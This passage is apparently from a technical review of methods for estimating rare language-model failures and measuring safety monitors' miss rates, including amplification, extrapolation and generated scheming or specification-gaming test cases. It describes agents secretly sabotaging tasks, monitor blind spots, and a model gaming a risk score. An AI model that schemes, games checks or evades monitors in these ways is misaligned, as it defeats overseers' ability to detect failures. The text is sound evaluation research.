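p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) × p(x) ÷ Z(λ)

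Here p(x) is the output's probability under the original model, φ(x) is its score, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores. With λ = −0.1, a revision that lowers the score by 1.35 points is accepted with probability e^(−0.135), or 87%. The method is Markov-chain sampling, because each output depends only on the one before it.

Dorman and colleagues strengthened the bias in ten steps, then combined the samples from all the steps and used importance weights to recover the original probabilities. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories would write text that is very hard to read. They also looked for outputs with extremely high or low probability under the model. The main experiment used one opening. For a similar number of generated tokens, direct sampling found few or no outputs in the tails, while the revised outputs covered those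 ranges.

In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues report estimating probabilities as low as 1 in 100 trillion from about a million samples, and call this a 100-million-fold improvement. That figure compares their sample size with the number of direct samples that would contain one such output on average, so no direct test has confirmed it. They are more cautious in the paper, where they report that doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, and conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

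Surprisingly, many of the hard-to-read outputs were strings such as "Trurururu", which score as university-level prose because they have long words and few full stops. A search for high scores also finds outputs that the scoring rule gets wrong. If a language-model judge gave the scores, the search would collect the judge's false positives in the same way.

### What a test of a monitor would need

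If one of these methods produces complete outputs, a tester could run a monitor on them. In the worked example, the last set contains about 100 collisions in roughly the proportions expected in operation, so they need no weights. If the monitor fails to flag 20 of them, its estimated miss rate is 20%. The other two methods give weighted outputs, so the tester would calculate a weighted miss rate, as in importance sampling.

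If the monitor misses very few failures, the tester can continue splitting, now keeping the failures with the lowest monitor scores. For a monitor that misses 1 failure in 1,000, three more levels that each keep one run in ten would reach the misses, using 2,700 more runs. Multiplying the last three factors gives the miss rate, and multiplying all nine gives the missed-failure rate.

Searching in stages works only if the score that guides the search is independent of the monitor. If the tester uses one toxicity classifier to guide the search towards toxic answers and then tests a similar classifier as the monitor, the search will favour failures that both detect, and the measured recall will be too high.

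The standard error must also account for similarity between failures that descend from the same early survivor. A miss rate of 20% measured on a hundred independent failures would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the hundred all descend from ten early survivors, and those from the same survivor closely resemble each other, the standard error could be nearly 13 points.

The cases must also represent real use. Liu and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues estimate probabilities for fixed prompts, so a tester would have to repeat the estimate for many prompts from the operating distribution. Parulekar and Liu's method produces activations without text, so a judge would have nothing to read, and only a monitor that works on those same activations could score them.

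None of these studies estimates how often a monitor misses failures. Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens could filter out unreadable text with little compute, but they don't measure how much of that text it would miss. Eshra and colleagues encountered a working filter by accident, the provider's safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It blocked 73% of their initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth level, because a blocked prompt can't produce a long answer, so the search moved towards prompts that pass. Their estimate therefore covers the model and the filter together. It doesn't give the filter's recall, which would also require knowing how many blocked prompts would have led to a 20,000-token answer.

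## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Importance sampling and splitting both have to reach the rare failure itself. With extrapolation, the tester measures the risk of failure where it is easy to measure, fits a line, and extends the line to where failures are too rare to count. Researchers have extrapolated from a small number of queries to a large one, and from a model that fails often to a safer version that rarely fails. In both cases, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the line stays straight beyond the measured range.

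### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even when a test produces no failures, it can show how close the system came to failing. Jones and colleagues measure this by each query's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that the query produces a failure. A query with p = 0.001 will almost certainly look safe if the tester runs it once, but the tester can still measure p from the model's token probabilities or by running the query many times. The p of a service's riskiest query rises as the service handles more queries, and the method forecasts this rise.

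1. Draw test queries from the operating distribution and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 2 in 1,000 reach the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.
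5. Read off the score that 1 query in n exceeds, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows, and the line is straight in the one called the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern. They support the assumption with an analogy to how language models improve with training, and with the accuracy of their forecasts.

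Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 1-in-100 query has p = 0.0001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has p = 0.001. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points alone. The score then rises by 0.29 each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which is the same as multiplying −log p by 0.75:

| Rarity of the query | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
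| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

So the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about 2% of the time. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the score can't produce a probability above 1. A tester who extrapolated p directly might continue its tenfold rise between the first two rows, which would give 0.1 at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 at 1 in 10 million.

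The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the highest scores. If the 1-in-1,000 query had p = 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would rise from 0.02 to 0.06.

The same line implies that about 1 in 7 million queries have p above 0.1. Adding up p along the line gives about 5 failures per million queries from the riskiest 1%. In 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure would then be 42%, although even the riskiest query would probably be answered safely. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the chance of at least one failure can be high when no single query has a high p.

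Extreme queries may contribute less to a failure rate than the method's emphasis on them suggests. In this example, queries rarer than 1 in 100,000 cause only about 6% of the failures from the riskiest 1% of queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues used small subsets to forecast the highest p in much larger ones. They did this for two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. To save compute, they usually defined p as the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful answer.

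Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of over 1,000 on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time and had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

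A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real failures. It counted any answer containing a key piece of the information as a failure, and measured p by sampling at least 100 answers to each query. In 75% of the cases where no test query had a p above 0.5 but a later query did, the method predicted that one would.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate p for harmful answers in any wording, rather than for a fixed answer. The researchers took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query with p above a given level. The predictions matched the results well, but the test was easy. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups.

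### When the test queries don't represent real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. Even without such changes, a small test can miss a risky kind of query, just as importance sampling can miss a type of failure. If 1 in 10,000 queries is of the risky kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the line fitted to its results reflects only the other queries.

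Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They took p to be the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 on a small Qwen model was too low by a factor of about 60. The example was chosen to show a large error, but it is still striking because the forecast covered only an eightfold increase in prompts. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually within a factor of ten over a hundredfold increase.

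A likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic by giving one model the same instruction, so the queries were probably much more alike than real prompts. Forecasts for real traffic may therefore be worse than the 86% suggests.

Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues tended to be too high. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to 1 in 1,800. The fit therefore makes scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. An unseen kind of risky query can easily outweigh this bias, so the bias does not provide a safety margin.

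Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. A chatbot, for example, could learn to put the offensive word later in its reply.

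### Ten scores can't show that the line is straight

Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with a number called the tail index, ξ. When ξ is zero, the line stays straight. When ξ is positive, the highest scores grow faster than the line predicts, so the forecast is too low. When ξ is negative, the highest scores level off and the forecast is too high.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily an estimate of ξ can mislead. A pilot study used 2,000 prompts and fitted a curve to the 100 most toxic completions from a Qwen model. Adding noise to the model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. The pilot passed a standard test of how well the curve fits the data, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.

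The choice of score also matters. Zhou first used a classifier's toxicity probabilities and got values of ξ around 0.9 to 1.2 for four models, which would mean very heavy tails. Zhou traced this to scores piling up just below 1. When Zhou spread the scores out with log(s ÷ (1 − s)), where s is the toxicity probability, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. This somewhat supports fitting a straight line to scores on a stretched scale, as Jones and colleagues do. But the later estimates use only about 300 completions per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's protocol requires.

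The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) ÷ √k, where k is the number of scores in the fit. With ten scores and a straight line, it is about 0.3. In the worked example, suppose that the line has the right slope at the 1-in-1,000 query but ξ is off by that much:

| True tail index | p of the 1-in-100,000 query |
|---|---|
| −0.3 (scores level off) | 0.006 |
| 0 (straight line) | 0.02 |
| 0.3 (scores speed up) | 0.14 |

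Ten scores aren't enough to distinguish between these cases. A tester with 10,000 queries can at least use the first 1,000 to forecast the result for all 10,000 and check whether the line still fits. If it does, a forecast for 100,000 is more credible, though a kind of query that appears once in 50,000 would probably be missing from the tester's 10,000.

### From a less safe model to a safer one

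Developers usually have a less safe version of their model, such as a copy from before safety training. Failures that are rare in the finished model may be common in that copy. A method called logit-path extrapolation creates a series of models between the two. Logits are the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities for the next token. At each step of an answer, the method takes a weighted average of the two models' logits and samples the next token from it.

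Suppose that mixtures with 60%, 50% and 40% of the less safe model fail on 16%, 4% and 1% of rollouts. Each step of ten percentage points divides the failure rate by four. Four more steps reach the safe model, so its estimated failure rate is 1% ÷ 4⁴, or about 4 in 100,000. Measuring the three mixtures might take a few thousand rollouts, while measuring the safe model directly would take about 2.5 million for a relative error of 10%.

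Logit-path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The test used harmful requests that the original model had never answered in 100 rollouts, and the task was to pick out the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This is good evidence that it ranks requests correctly, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate, because estimates that were all ten times too high would have ranked the requests equally well.

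### Amplify, locate, estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues extended the idea in a method called ALE ("amplify, locate, estimate"). It needs labelled rollouts from only one point on the path, and it chooses that point without labels.

**Amplify.** ALE starts with two versions of a model, M before safety training and N after it. For each possible next token u, it calculates how much more likely M makes that token:

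d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)

It then builds a family of models by adding a multiple of this difference to M:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × d(u) − log Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives M, and setting it to −1 gives N. Positive values go beyond M, and larger ones reverse the safety training more strongly. If M gives an unsafe token ten times the probability that N does, each unit increase in α multiplies that token's probability by ten before the division by Z.

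In the secure-code test mentioned earlier, Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality check. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 rollouts.

The failure rate can't rise above 100%, so the line must bend as failures become common. The tester needs a value of α high enough to produce plenty of failures but below this bend. Reichherzer and colleagues look for such a value by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from those of M. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_α ÷ p_M) over the amplified model's outputs. This measure needs no labels, so 128 rollouts at each value of α are enough.

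This works because amplification mainly moves probability from safe outputs to failures. If it did nothing else, the divergence would rise until every output failed and then level off at −log q, where q is M's failure rate. That is 9.2 for a q of 1 in 10,000. In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model writes, so the divergence levels off at a higher value, and a failure rate calculated from it would be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the divergence only to find a stretch where the logarithm of the failure rate seems to rise steadily, and they measure at the upper end of that stretch.

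**Estimate.** The tester draws about 1,000 new rollouts at the chosen α, called α*, and has a judge label them. The share that fail gives one point on the line. The slope comes from the same failures, through this identity:

slope of log P at α = average of G over failures sampled at α

P is the failure rate, and G measures how quickly the log-probability of a particular output y grows with α:

G(y) = sum over tokens of [d(token written) − average d over all possible tokens]

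The average uses the amplified model's probabilities at that point in the text. To see why the identity holds, write P(α) as the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs. The rate of change of each p_α(y) is p_α(y) × G(y), so

P′(α) ÷ P(α) = sum over failing y of [p_α(y) ÷ P(α)] × G(y)

The left side is the slope of log P. The fraction in brackets is the probability of y among failures, so the right side is the average of G over failures. The estimated failure rate at any other value, β, is then

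P(β) = P(α*) × e^((β − α*) × slope)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail at α* = 4, and their average G is 1.5. The estimated failure rate of M is 0.1 × e^(−6), or about 1 in 4,000. For the safety-trained model N, it is 0.1 × e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 18,000. If G has a standard deviation of 1 among the failures, the slope has a standard error of 0.1. Over the five units from α* to N, that error grows to a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6, which is much larger than the 10% error from counting 100 failures.

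### How well ALE's estimates matched direct counts

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model version. In 29, the model had to write one short expression. In the other 12, it wrote a complete function, which a benchmark's automatic tests then checked. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 combinations, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4.

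The ALE paper claims that the method works down to failure rates of about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled rollouts, plus unlabelled ones, but the lowest rates in the comparison were a few in 100,000. In a related check on 49 short-expression targets, 1,024 direct rollouts produced no failures for 30 targets, so a tester could have reported only an upper limit on the failure rate for those targets.

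On the short expressions, importance sampling with a carefully chosen test distribution was slightly more accurate than ALE, typically off by a factor of 1.19 rather than 1.36, but it needed about four times as many labelled rollouts. ALE was also more accurate than a line fitted to four values of α with the same total number of labels, which was typically off by a factor of 2.1.

The 41 estimates exclude one pair of model versions. For that pair, 698 of 1,024 amplified rollouts failed, and its two estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the rollouts fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after they had the direct counts for that pair. If both estimates counted as misses, ALE would be within a factor of three in 37 of 43 estimates.

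All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. For a service with varied users, a tester would need to sample prompts from the distribution the service receives in use. The theory allows this, but the experiments did not test it.

### Where the line bends

The overestimates for the excluded pair came from measuring too close to saturation, where the failure rate has begun to level off. The slope measured there is too small, so the line falls too slowly when extended back to the safe model. In the example above, a slope of 1.0 instead of 1.5 would make N's estimated failure rate 12 times too high. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved α* up by one unit for 35 targets, only 6 estimates were within a factor of three. When they moved it down by two units, ALE gave 31 estimates, 29 of them within a factor of three.

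The line can also bend the other way if failures take several forms that respond differently to amplification. Suppose that form A has a slope of 2 and form B a slope of 1:

| | Form A | Form B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 rollouts at α = 4 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Failures per 100,000 rollouts of N | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The average slope at α = 4 is 1.95, so ALE would estimate 0.6 failures per 100,000, about a sixth of the true rate. Form B makes up 5% of the failures in the test but nearly 90% of those in the finished model.

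One benchmark task shows how different the remaining failures can be. It checks whether code loads a file in a way that lets an attacker run commands. After safety training, direct sampling of two later versions found 13 failures in 150,000 rollouts. All 13 programs used the safe loader and failed the test only because they didn't catch an error, so none showed the danger the test was meant to detect. Only one of the 13 also appeared among the amplified failures. ALE's estimate was close for one version and eight times too low for the other. The close estimate may be partly luck, since the amplified failures were mostly different programs.

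The same labelled batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't assume a straight-line trend but works only if the amplified model writes the relevant failures. The table shows four of the twelve results for complete functions. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

| Task and version | Failures per 100,000 | Share of these programs also seen under amplification | ALE ratio | Importance-sampling ratio |
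|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 12 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| File loading, later version | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 390 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Text-pattern search, later version | 19 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Importance sampling gave the better estimate when amplification reproduced nearly all the programs, but its estimate was far too low when amplification reproduced few. The tester can't know which case applies, because calculating the share of programs reproduced requires the rare failures themselves. A large gap between the two estimates shows that at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both could have missed a kind of failure that amplification doesn't make more common.

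### Extrapolating the monitor's misses separately

All these forecasts estimate how often the system fails. They don't measure a monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, which may be very different for an amplified model than for the real one. To estimate how often the monitor misses a failure, the tester has to extrapolate the rate of missed failures separately.

This works because ALE's identity holds for any event whose definition doesn't change with α. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of the 100 failures in the earlier batch of 1,000 rollouts at α* = 4. G averages 1.6 over the flagged failures and 1.1 over the missed ones, which is consistent with the overall average of 1.5.

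| | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified model, per 1,000 rollouts | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Safety-trained model, per 100,000 rollouts | 2.7 | 8.2 | 25% |

The monitor catches 80% of failures in the test but only 25% in the finished model. This could easily happen if amplification mostly adds blatant failures, which are easier to catch. If amplification mostly added subtle failures, the monitor would do better on the finished model than in the test.

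The separate estimates are also less certain. With only 20 missed failures, and again a standard deviation of 1 for G, the missed-failure rate could be off by a factor of three either way. The tester would need about 500 missed failures to reduce this error to 25%, even if the line is straight. As with importance sampling, a monitor that reads internal signals should score the safety-trained model's signals.

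The method of Jones and colleagues could work the same way if p(x) were redefined as the probability that an output fails and the monitor doesn't flag it. The ten highest-scoring queries might then be quite different. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as an early warning, but with the original definition of p(x) this would track only the system's failures, whether or not the monitor caught them. Neither they nor Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolated a monitor's misses, so no results show whether the misses follow a straight line.

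## Generating failure cases to test a monitor

The methods described so far draw failures from the system itself or from a close variant of it. When the system produces too few, testers can write failures by hand or have a generative model make them. Testers can then use these cases to measure a monitor's recall on each type of failure, as long as the cases really are failures and resemble those that occur in use.

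Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 3,010 test cases for *AutoMonitor-Bench* and used them to test 22 language models as monitors. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied language-model monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a harmful goal while appearing to do its assigned task. They tuned the monitors on 2,000 generated sessions and tested them on 7,500 sessions that were more realistic.

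The usual procedure has six steps:

1. List the types of failure, using policies and incident records.
2. Write scenarios for each type.
3. Produce a full transcript or simulated scene from each scenario.
4. Confirm that the failure occurs in it.
5. Add comparable safe cases.
6. Remove duplicates and keep training cases out of the test.

### Listing types and writing scenarios

A list of failure types drawn from policies and incident records will have gaps, because policies cover only what the developer forbids and records cover only what has already gone wrong. To look for gaps, a tester can take recorded incidents that weren't used to make the list and try to assign each one to a type. If 30 such incidents all fit, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of recorded incidents outside the list is 9.5%. The share of all failures outside the list may be larger, because the records omit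 failures that nobody noticed.

A language model that writes hundreds of scenarios tends to repeat itself. To avoid this, Storf and colleagues' STRIDE pipeline combines items from lists of 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 harmful goals. In their Gloom pipeline, a model first invents scenarios and then several different misdeeds for each, so that it doesn't use the same simple trick in every scenario.

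Lists like these add variety, but their proportions are arbitrary. Fourteen of STRIDE's 77 settings are futuristic, and one involves building self-replicating space probes. The number of generated cases of each type therefore can't be used to estimate how often that type occurs.

### Producing the transcript or scene

The cheapest way to generate a session is to have one model write all of it, including the results of every tool the agent calls. STRIDE does this, and its sessions have a median length of about 4,500 tokens. Gloom uses one model to play the agent and another to play the computer it works on. Its sessions have about as many turns as STRIDE's but are nearly five times as long. In both, the typical fault is an invented tool result that no real computer would return.

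Storf and colleagues avoided this fault in their test set by running agents in real software environments. Each agent had an ordinary main task, such as adding storage to a cloud service. In half of the final cases, the agent also had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as adding a hidden administrator account. The researchers removed those instructions from the transcript before giving it to the monitor.

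An agent instructed to misbehave can reveal those instructions in its work. Storf and colleagues found that monitors sometimes caught an agent because it had written comments or chosen names that referred to making its behaviour "subtle". An agent that misbehaves without being told to may not leave these clues, so recall measured on instructed failures may overstate how many uninstructed failures a monitor would catch.

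For driving, testers can use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained one to produce potential failures of a self-driving car at a four-way intersection, starting from any given traffic situation. Training needed no outside data and no knowledge of how the car's software works. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes diffusion models that generate errors in what the car observes, chosen to cause a collision. While the car drives, faster copies of these models supply possible failures to its planner, which had fewer failures and delays than a standard controller.

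In a simulator, the tester can run a generated scene and see whether the car crashes. It's harder to know whether real sensors would ever make the generated errors. If a developer has used a failure generator to build a monitor, the cases for testing that monitor should come from a different source.

### Confirming that the failure occurs

A program can confirm most reliably that a failure occurred. After the realistic sessions, Storf and colleagues checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had completed its harmful task. They left out about 49% of the runs with a harmful task because the check found no success. They couldn't tell whether the agents in those runs had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. Their results therefore apply only to completed sabotage, and recall on failed attempts could be higher or lower.

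To collect cases of sycophancy, where a model gives way to a user's opinion, Yang, Hu and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a misleading cue, such as a user saying they are certain that the answer is D. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and gave the suggested wrong answer with it. This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

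Other failures need a judge that doesn't overlook the same cases as the monitor. Storf and colleagues therefore told their judge, but not the monitor, what the agent was supposed to have done. They asked the judge to verify that, which is much easier than discovering it.

In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the real task. Yang, Hu and colleagues had two people review each candidate case of this and kept it only if both agreed, which makes the labels more trustworthy but removes borderline cases. Storf and colleagues similarly kept only STRIDE transcripts with perfect verification scores. A monitor's recall is probably higher on such clear-cut failures than on the full range of failures.

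### How many generated failures are invalid

A generated case may not be a real failure, and researchers have measured this fault most carefully for image classifiers. A generator starts from an image that the classifier recognises and alters it until the classifier gives a different answer. The new answer is a mistake only if the image still shows the original object.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) recruited 364 participants and had two of them assess each altered image. An image counted as valid if both could recognise it as something the classifier was meant to handle. The table shows results for a diffusion model making the larger of two sizes of change.

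| Images | Apparent failures | Valid | Valid and still showing the original object | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Photographs of teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Photographs of pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Other generators did better on the simple images. For handwritten digits, 44% of the apparent failures from another type of model were usable. But no generator was reliable on every kind of image, and without the human check, a tester would usually have counted many false failures as real.

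False failures can lower a monitor's measured recall, as a judge's false positives do, but they can also raise it. Suppose 50 of 100 apparent failures are real and the monitor flags 40 of those 50, a true recall of 80%. If the other 50 are unrecognisable smears and the monitor flags them all, its measured recall is 90%.

Invalid test cases probably become a bigger problem as systems improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which people judged generated failures invalid more often when the system under test was good. This makes sense because a generator has to distort an image further to fool a better classifier. Testers of systems that rarely fail will probably have the same difficulty.

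More recent generators can do much better, though the evidence is often weak. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), human raters judged that the original object was still present in 79% of the images from a new method, compared with 46% and 29% for two older ones. The 46% figure comes from only four images. Agreement between the raters was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

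The new method also lowered an object detector's confidence in the objects in every road scene it generated, but people did not check those scenes. Checking matters because if the generator has erased a pedestrian, a detector that finds no pedestrian is right. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and diffusion models to alter existing images, reports that 299 of 300 altered images for a classification test kept their labels. On driving images, however, the pedestrians were still present in only 11 of the 13 cases where raters reached a consensus. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

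Keeping generated images closer to typical ones makes more of them valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), doing so raised the share of handwritten digits that two assessors accepted from 44% to 80%. The 44% comes from only 25 images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. This restriction may also exclude unusual but genuine digits, and a monitor is more likely to miss failures on those.

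### What realism scores can check

Human checks are slow, so testers also use automatic scores. Most of these scores compare generated images with real ones, so they don't detect when a 4 has turned into a normal 9. Maryam and colleagues relied on people for this reason. *XMutant* (2025) combines an automatic check with a questionnaire in which people name the digit they see. An image counts as valid if they name any digit, and its label counts as correct if they name the intended one.

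Automatic scores are more reliable for comparing generator settings than for approving single cases. In the HyperNet study, a common realism score ranked the settings much as human raters did (correlation 0.82). But *TestifAI* (2026) shows that a recognisable altered image and an unrecognisable one can get the same score on a similar measure.

For text, STRIDE has a second language model guess whether a transcript is real, explain its guess and rate the transcript's realism from 1 to 10. The generator revises the transcript until the rating reaches 7, usually within three or four rounds. In early runs, the second model often called the misbehaviour unrealistic, so the generator removed it and the transcript no longer showed a failure. Storf and colleagues fixed this by telling both models to ignore the misbehaviour when judging realism. A tester who uses such a loop should check again that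 the failure is present after the last revision.

Passing this test shows that the transcript satisfies one model. A more independent check is to mix generated transcripts with real ones and ask people, or a model that took no part in the generation, to sort them. If they sort about half of the transcripts correctly, they can't tell the two kinds apart.

### Safe cases, duplicates and leakage

A test that contains only failures can't show whether a monitor detects failures or flags everything. The test also needs safe cases, which should come from the same scenarios and generator as the failures. If the failures all came from Gloom and the safe cases from STRIDE, a monitor could score well by flagging long transcripts. Both pipelines therefore produce both kinds of case, and Gloom can also generate a clumsy agent that makes honest mistakes. Yang, Hu and colleagues go further and pair each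 failure with a safe response to the same task. A quick way to check for remaining superficial differences is to see whether a very simple classifier, given only features such as length, can separate failures from safe cases.

Reworded copies of a scenario, like repeated runs on the same input, make a result look more precise than it is. If 500 failures are 25 versions each of 20 scenarios, the standard error of an 80% recall could be 8.9 percentage points instead of 1.8. Besides removing identical text, the tester should look for cases with the same plot and treat each plot as one case, because reworded copies don't match exactly.

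The same kind of overlap can leak training cases into the test. Yang, Hu and colleagues made sure that no solution or reasoning transcript appeared in both the training and test sets. But two different transcripts can share a scenario or cue wording, and a monitor can learn to recognise those. It's safer to divide the scenarios between training and test before generating cases from them.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

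The benchmark has 1,505 failures, each with a safe counterpart. Of these 3,010 cases, 1,172 test for safety and permission violations, 962 for sycophancy and bias, and 876 for specification gaming. Some of the safety cases are pairs of secure and insecure code for the same task. Other safety cases come from a public collection in which people marked the better of two chatbot replies. The gaming cases are existing test questions with an added temptation, such as a bonus for finishing today or a note that the system accepts the model's own report of whether its code passed.

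Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70% across the 22 monitors. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate, while GPT-oss-120b had the lowest false alarm rate but a much higher miss rate. The table gives results for four monitors that had to answer yes or no without giving evidence.

| Monitor | Missed: safety violations | Missed: sycophancy and bias | Missed: specification gaming | False alarms, all types |
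|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |

Asking monitors to quote evidence usually lowered either their miss rate or their false alarm rate but raised the other. Gemini's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Both rates fell for Qwen3-14B.

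These false alarm rates would be too high for real use, but the safe cases are responses to difficult requests, so the rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the chatbot reply that people prefer isn't necessarily harmless. The researchers trained a small monitor on such replies, and it still missed 13% of the failures of this type and flagged 16% of the safe replies. The same model trained on the code pairs missed almost no insecure code and flagged only 3% of the secure code. Wrong labels could explain part of this difference, but conversations may also be harder to judge than code.

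Training on the benchmark's easier types did not reliably help with specification gaming. After training on 153,581 cases that included no gaming, the small monitor missed 70% of gaming in code, up from 49%. Its false alarm rate on those tasks fell from 35% to 7%, so it missed more partly because it flagged less often overall. Comparing the monitor before and after training at the same false alarm rate would show whether it had become worse at recognising gaming.

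Yang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose verifiable cases over naturally occurring ones. The gaming responses also came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer models may fail in ways that are harder to detect.

### How well tuning on generated cases carried over

Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and picked the combination that did best on the generated sessions. They then scored that monitor on the realistic sessions by its average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The monitor chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866, and the one chosen on Gloom scored 0.853.

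A monitor that the researchers chose and refined on 1,000 separate sessions from the realistic environments scored 0.81, no better than one tuned on generated sessions. This comparison used a limited tuning procedure and only some of the environments, but it suggests that generated sessions are good enough for choosing a monitor.

Rewriting the best prompts, by hand or automatically, usually either didn't improve the monitor on the realistic sessions or made it worse, because the new prompts were fitted to quirks of the generated data. The only significant gain came from rewriting by hand on STRIDE. In a smaller trial with an open model, Kimi K2.6, choosing a good prompt raised the score by 0.19. Changing the prompt further or training the model did not clearly improve on that.

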